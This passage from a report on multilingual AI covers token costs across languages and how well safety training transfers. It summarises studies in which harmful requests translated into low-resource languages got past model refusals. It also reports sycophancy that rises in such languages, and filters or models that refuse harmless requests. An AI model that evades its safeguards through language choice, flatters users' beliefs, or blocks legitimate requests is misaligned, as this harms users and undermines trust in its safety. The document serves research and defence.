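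MMLU and AfroBench contain no speech, but a system that cannot understand speech is of little use in a language that people rarely write. A good exam score also does not show that a model will refuse harmful requests in the same language. Most languages have no test. Anthropic's table has 15 languages, Global-MMLU has 42 and AfroBench has 64, though 60% of those 64 appear in fewer than five of its datasets. Languages in the lowest of the six resource classes have almost no data from which to build a test.

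### Why the same text costs more

A model that answers equally well in two languages may still cost more to use in one of them. Providers usually bill by the token, a piece of text from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A tokenizer cuts text into these pieces. *The Nordic token tax* (Silfverström, 2026) explains how engineers build the vocabulary before they train the model. They start with single characters and run a program over a large collection of text. The program finds the two pieces that most often appear next to each other and adds the joined pair to the vocabulary as a new piece. It repeats this, treating each new piece as a unit, until the vocabulary is full. In English, for example, *t* and *h* often appear together, so *th* enters the vocabulary early and later joins with *e* to make *the*.

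Each round adds only the most frequent pair to the vocabulary. If most of the text is English, most of the added pairs are English, and the vocabulary fills up before many pairs from rarer languages are added. Words in those languages then stay in fragments. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 has a vocabulary of about 200,000 entries, in which *meeting* is one token but the Swedish *mötet* ("the meeting") is two, *mö* and *tet*.

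Swedish shares most of its letters with English and can reuse some English tokens, but Amharic is written in a different script and can't reuse any. Many tokenizers also start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, rather than characters. An English letter takes one byte and an Amharic character takes three, so a tokenizer that has learned little Amharic may split a single character into several tokens.

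LILT's *Introducing CLEAR* (2026) describes the Coalition for Language Equity in AI Research (CLEAR) as an interdisciplinary group that wants AI systems to represent neglected languages better. In September 2026, CLEAR gave an example of a sentence that takes 13 tokens in English, 26 in Malayalam and 78 in Amharic. The sentence's token premium, which is the number of tokens it needs in another language divided by the number it needs in English, is 2 in Malayalam and 6 in Amharic.

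Suppose a provider charges $5 per million tokens and a report takes 100,000 tokens in English. Processing the report costs 50 cents in English and $3 in Amharic at a premium of 6. If the model also answers in Amharic, the answer costs six times as much and takes longer to appear, because models produce tokens one after another. The premium also reduces how much text fits in a model's context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle at once. A window that just holds a 300-page book in English would hold only about the first 50 pages of its Amharic translation.

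In 2023, Ahia, Kumar and colleagues found in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* that speakers of many languages paid more than English speakers to use language models and got poorer results. The price per token can fall without changing the ratio between what these speakers and English speakers pay, because it falls for every language.

### Whether newer tokenizers are fairer

A single sentence can be unrepresentative, and a premium depends on the tokenizer as well as the language. *Inherited Weights* (Camara, 2026) tested seven tokenizers from 2023 and 2024 on 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. The premium for Amharic fell from as much as 10 with older tokenizers to 6.8 with the newest commercial one, but an Amharic speaker would still pay almost seven times as much for the same text. Indigenous languages of South America, which use the Latin alphabet,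 had premiums between 1.6 and 2.7.

Camara also points out that most models outside the United States and China are adaptations of a few existing models and inherit their vocabularies. A company in Paraguay that adapts a foreign model for Guarani will therefore also inherit that model's premium for Guarani. A vocabulary based on Portuguese did better than every global tokenizer in the study for 11 of 13 Latin-alphabet languages from poorer regions. It cut the premium for Guarani and Quechua by about 24%.

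Silfverström, a co-founder of the AI company Klang, sent 3,000 sentences in five languages to twelve of the newest models, from nine companies, and counted the tokens that each company billed. In the results, published on Klang's blog, Swedish took between 32% and 68% more tokens than English, and Finnish took up to twice as many. The test included no low-resource language, so it doesn't show how far the premium for Amharic has fallen since 2024. But Swedish has plenty of digital text and still costs almost a third more than English even on the model with the smallest gap, so more text alone is unlikely to remove the premium for other languages.

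### What causes the premium, and what reduces it

English-heavy training text explains only part of the gap in token counts between languages. In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained about 7,000 tokenizers, each on a single language, so that no language had to share a vocabulary with English. They covered 97 languages and used 300 megabytes of text for each. When they compared tokenizers with the same vocabulary size on translations of the same sentences, the number of tokens still varied widely between languages, and English was among those that needed the fewest.

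One reason is that most tokenizers first split text at spaces and never join pieces across them. Even a very common phrase therefore takes at least one token per word, and languages differ greatly in how many words they use. Arnett and colleagues cite a single Eastern Canadian Inuktitut word that means "They wanted to catch a walrus". The splitting rule affects such a language very differently from English, which needs six words to say the same thing.

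The team tried several remedies. For seven languages with especially high token counts, they trained new tokenizers on text that matched English text in content, in case the original text had been poor or unusual. This lowered the counts by only about 1%. Giving every language a larger vocabulary reduced the number of tokens but did not significantly narrow the differences between languages. The differences shrank sharply when the team gave each language a vocabulary of a different size. They worked out how quickly each language's token count fell as its vocabulary grew, then chose the sizes at which all the languages should reach the same count. Allowing tokens to extend across spaces, so that a common phrase can become one token, reduced both the average number of tokens and the differences between languages at every vocabulary size they tried.

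Having models read bytes directly, without a vocabulary, would not close the gap, because some languages need far more bytes than English for the same content. Shan, a language of Myanmar, needs 3.94 times as many, so its premium would be almost 4.

Arnett and colleagues did not train any language models with their tokenizers, so they cannot say whether the remedies would affect the quality of answers. They suspect that very long tokens could do harm, because a model does a certain amount of computation for each token and would do less of it for the same text. Moving from tokenizers for one language to a multilingual model is also difficult in practice. All the model's languages share one vocabulary, so adding entries for Burmese means either fewer for other languages or a larger vocabulary.

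### What this means for transfer

The rise in Yoruba scores is the best evidence here that improvements in general models will carry over to other languages. Differences between models of the same generation also support this view. Opus 5.5 scores 1.2 points higher than Haiku 5.5 in Spanish and 9.3 points higher in Yoruba. If both models learned from a similar mix of languages, the amount of Yoruba text cannot explain the larger difference, and the most likely explanation is that a more capable model makes better use of the little text there is. But developers may also have collected or generated more Yoruba data for their newer models, in which case deliberate work on the language explains part of the rise.

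A translated exam is also about the easiest test of transfer. A model that has learned chemistry from English textbooks needs only enough Yoruba to understand the question. It cannot learn Nigerian inheritance law in the same way unless someone has written about it in English, and English text will not teach it to write natural Yoruba. Yoruba has far more text than most languages, and the poor results for Wolof in 2024 suggest that transfer requires a minimum amount of text in the language, though newer models may need less. Results on questions written by speakers of languages like Wolof would be much more informative than another point gained in Yoruba.

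Transfer between languages cannot lower the token premium, because engineers fix the vocabulary before training. Even if a future model answered equally well in Amharic and English, an Amharic speaker could still pay six times as much for the same text. Better tokenizers could reduce that difference, but developers would have to design them for this purpose and train new models to use them.

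## Whether safety training carries over to other languages

Developers usually put a language model through safety training before release to teach it to refuse harmful requests, such as how to break into a house, while still answering harmless ones, such as which lock to buy. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges that this training is rarely done in languages other than English, and only in a handful of high-resource ones. Speakers of all other languages depend for their protection on cross-lingual transfer, meaning that safety training in one language carries over to others.

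*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways safety training can fail in other languages. An ordinary user may ask a question in Hausa and get an unsafe answer without trying to bypass the safeguards. An attacker may also choose a language because its safeguards are weaker. The ordinary user needs protection in the language they use, but an attacker can exploit any poorly protected language the model understands, and the victims may speak any language.

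### The first studies

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) tested whether translating harmful English requests would get them past the safeguards of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The English originals succeeded less than 1% of the time, translations into high- and mid-resource languages less than 15% of the time, and translations into the most effective single languages nearly half the time. The paper's best-known figure, 79%, is for several low-resource languages combined, so it describes an attacker who can try one language after another and overstates the risk in any single language.

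*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Deng and colleagues found harmful content about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. In *All Languages Matter*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023) tested four models and found that safety training in English carried over somewhat to other languages, but not enough to replace training in those languages.

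### Whether the gap persists

In August 2026, Lemofouet and colleagues published a systematic review of 50 papers, selected from about 1,500, and concluded that the gap persists. However, several of the attack rates they cite are for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so those rates are weak evidence about current systems.

The gap is still very wide in small open models. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) translated 385 harmful requests into 18 languages, sorted into four groups by the amount of training data available. Llama 3.1 8B complied with about 8% of the requests in the best-resourced group, which includes English and Spanish, and with nearly 80% in the least-resourced group. In that last group, Qwen2.5 7B complied with about 55% and Aya Expanse 8B with about 35%. These rates count every answer that was not a refusal as compliance, so they include some useless answers. All three models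 date from 2024, but people can run models of this size on their own hardware, without a provider's filters.

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models in October 2026, using harmless and harmful requests set in local situations. The requests were in English and ten African languages, including Amharic, Swahili, Wolof and Yoruba. Native speakers checked the requests and their translations. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded the answers for how well they handled risk and how well they used the language.

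| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.1 | 66.9 | 6.4 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

GPT-5.6 Luna's safety score in the African languages is 98% of its score in English, compared with 42% for Llama 3.1 8B. Luna falls 3.3 points short of a perfect score in the African languages and 1.2 points short in English. The grader came from the same model family as Luna and may have favored it. Even so, the gap between languages is now small in the best model, and the choice of model matters more than the language, since Gemini 3.6 Flash scored lower on safety in English than Luna did in the African languages.

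Some commercial models show the opposite gap, giving unsafe answers most often in English. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, collected 1.9 million answers in ten languages from GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models. They ran most models at several randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. Of these, 22 gave unsafe answers most often in English, including all the Grok and DeepSeek configurations. Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the prompts in Bengali, their safest language. GPT models more often followed the older pattern of doing worst in a low-resource language. On a second set of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English, though these were partly different models.

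Zhang and colleagues cannot explain the reversal. Their work also shows that translation errors can distort a test's results. Native speakers of three languages found notable problems in 11% of the prompts they checked. In one, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car", so a grader could mark harmless advice as unsafe. Such errors accounted for little of the overall difference between languages, but they produced some of the most extreme results.

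*LSR* (Faruna, 2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English, but only between 35% and 55% in four West African languages. The study used only 14 prompts per language, so a single answer changes a rate by seven points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop in all four languages, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

### Whether garbled answers protect anyone

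These failures may matter less than they seem to, because a model that barely knows a language can't give useful instructions in it. The 2023 results on GPT-4 partly support this. Attacks in some low-resource languages had low success rates because so many of the answers were unclear. Azime and colleagues saw the same thing in weaker models and call it "incidental non-assistance", meaning that the model fails to help only because its answer is incomplete or makes no sense. A test that counts such answers as safe will overrate the model's safety training.

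This accidental protection disappears as models learn the language. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 86.2 for language quality in the African languages, so its safety there has to come from its training. Zhang and colleagues found signs that Grok's safer results outside English came from failing to understand the prompts in only 2.2% of cases. The main worry is therefore a model that can write fluently in a language but has not yet learned to refuse harmful requests in it. The AfriGuard scores do not show this happening, since the models that wrote best were also the safest, but a comparison of five models from different developers cannot rule it out.

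The objection also offers little reassurance about ordinary users. Someone who asks whether a product is safe may act on a muddled answer that an attacker might discard. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2025 report of a model that, in Hausa, recommended toxic local products and presented them as safe for people.

### Failures that refusal tests miss

Sycophancy, the tendency to endorse what a user believes whether or not it is true, can also do harm. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured it in six open models across 38 languages. The study gave each model prompts that expressed an opinion and compared the probabilities the model assigned to two prepared replies, one that agreed and one that disagreed or declined. This avoids having to judge badly written answers.

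In high-resource languages the models preferred the agreeing reply in 21% to 37% of cases. In five languages almost absent from this kind of training, including Khmer and Lao, they did so in 35% to 57%. The increase was about as large for dangerous subjects, such as illegal activities, as for neutral ones, such as entertainment. In Qwen2.5 7B, for example, it was 19.8 points for dangerous subjects and 18.2 for neutral ones.

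Shah and colleagues treat the increase as a collapse of safety training, but part of it may occur because the models don't understand the replies. A model that understood neither reply would choose the agreeing one about half the time, so a rise from 28% to 57%, as in Mistral 7B, could mostly reflect more guessing. Guessing is less likely to explain the results for dangerous subjects in the worst languages, where several models preferred the agreeing reply more than 70% of the time. Two models built with particular low-resource languages in mind, Gemma 3 12B and Sarvam-M, showed almost no increase across the low-resource group, which suggests that deliberate work on a language can prevent the problem.

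Milder differences appear in everyday use of commercial models. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) analyzed 309,815 conversations with three Claude models in the 20 languages most used on its website. A Claude model labeled each conversation with the values Claude's replies expressed, using a list of 339 values such as encouragement and accuracy. Researchers then looked for values that often occurred together, and adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. Claude's replies expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic, for example by affirming people's ideas, and the most rigor in English and Russian, for example by correcting details. They were most cautious in English and most deferential in Arabic, though caution varied less between languages than warmth did.

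Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of its quality. The company does not know what causes the differences, or how many of them users would want, since norms of politeness vary by language. The Decoder, a technology news site, points out that the four scales Anthropic built from the values capture only about 15% of the remaining variation, and that the labels came from a model in the same family as those studied. The study did not measure whether the warmer answers were less accurate, so it is not evidence of sycophancy.

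### Why a model fails to refuse

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognize that the request is harmful and then act on that. If it answers instead, either step may have failed, and the answer alone does not show which. Earlier researchers mostly thought the first step failed because the model had seen too little of the language to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, examined the internals of three open models to find out which step fails.

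When a model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, called an activation. The team took harmful and harmless prompts in ten high-resource languages and calculated the average activation for each group. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction v that points from harmless to harmful. A new prompt with activation h gets the harmfulness score s = h · v, which is higher the further h lies in that direction. Refusal depended on this direction. When the team removed it, the models refused few harmful requests, even in high-resource languages.

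The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in six low-resource ones, including Swahili, Amharic and Burmese. The models still registered the harm in those six languages, since their scores separated harmful prompts from harmless ones well. In most of the 23 languages tested, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. But harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, so they were less likely to reach the level at which the models refuse. Artificially strengthening the harm signal increased refusals, and the low-resource languages needed a larger boost.

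This is good evidence that the second step often fails, at least in these 2024 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Ifebi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for languages with a moderate amount of data. But in some of their lowest-resource languages, the signal of harm fell almost to chance in the models' later layers, which suggests that the first step fails there. Both explanations are probably right, for different languages.

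### Repairs and what they cost

If a prompt's harmfulness already shows in the model's activations, developers may not need a large safety dataset for each language. Aziz and colleagues built a small classifier that reads a prompt's activation, strengthens the harm signal if the prompt looks harmful and removes it if the prompt looks harmless. They adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each target language. On average, refusals of harmful requests in the six low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 9.8% to 12.7%. Another method given the same examples refused 52.8% of the harmless requests. The classifier barely changed scores on a multilingual version of the MMLU exam.

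The models still answered about a third of the harmful requests. Without examples in the target language, the repair also made Llama worse at telling the two kinds of request apart, so data from high-resource languages was not always enough. But 64 examples is a small dataset that speakers of most languages could write. The repair also requires access to a model's internals, which only the developer has for a closed model.

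Another defence is a separate filter that checks each message before it reaches the model. In *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained one on 3,471 prompts in 11 languages to treat jailbreaks with the same intent alike in any language. It reached an F-score of 98.5% overall and 97.1% on languages that were not in its training data. But nearly half of the filters that Azime and colleagues tested in African languages scored 53.1% or less at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. Some missed harmful requests and others flagged harmless ones.

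An F-score does not show how often a filter would block ordinary users' harmless messages. Suppose one message in a thousand is harmful, and a filter catches every harmful one but also blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It would block about ten harmless messages for every harmful one.

The leading models seem to refuse few legitimate questions in other languages. *HealMed* (2026) put open-ended medical questions, all with legitimate answers, to four commercial models in nine languages. It reports that GPT-4o declined 0.44% of the questions overall and 2% of those in Zulu, while GPT-5.4 declined 0.06% overall and Gemini 3 Flash declined none. Borderline requests might produce more needless refusals.

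Training a model to handle a neglected language can also make it less safe. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which further training on a new language damaged a model's safeguards even though the training data were harmless. In another study they review, researchers trained open models to copy a stronger model's refusals. Some of those refusals were ambiguous, which made jailbreaks succeed up to 16.6 percentage points more often. Anyone who adapts an open model to a language such as Guarani therefore needs to retest its safety.

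### Who tests safety in other languages

Safety researchers have largely repeated the habit that Bender criticized. Lemofouet and colleagues report that a 2025 survey by Yong, Ermis and colleagues examined nearly 300 publications on language model safety and found a large and growing gap between work on English and work on other languages. According to *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), a test of refusals in Somali, the survey also called for safety researchers to better document the languages they study, in effect asking them to follow the Bender Rule.

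Tests in more languages also need graders who know those languages. Most of the recent studies used a language model to grade answers, because human experts are expensive. Zhang and colleagues found that their model's grades matched people's on 93% to 97% of answers, but for most languages the people relied on Google Translate. The Frontier Model Forum describes a joint exercise, led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, that translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. The automated grades differed materially from human experts' grades in several languages, most of all Japanese and Telugu. Of the safeguards tested, those against jailbreaks were the weakest, especially outside English.

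In the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026, developers recognized the need for stronger multilingual abilities and for tests in under-represented languages, according to the Forum's brief. The brief, published in July, concerns AI help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, areas where public tests are especially concentrated in English. It advises developers to have native speakers with expertise in the subject write the tests, to validate automated graders separately in each language, and to report results by language instead of as one average.

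Because nobody can test 7,000 languages in depth, the Forum suggests full testing for a set of priority languages, basic testing for others, and a "minimum safety floor" for low-resource ones. It wants jailbreak tests to cover a wider range of languages, since an attacker can use a language that few customers speak. The brief does not specify what the minimum should be, which languages belong in each group, or when developers should have the tests in place.
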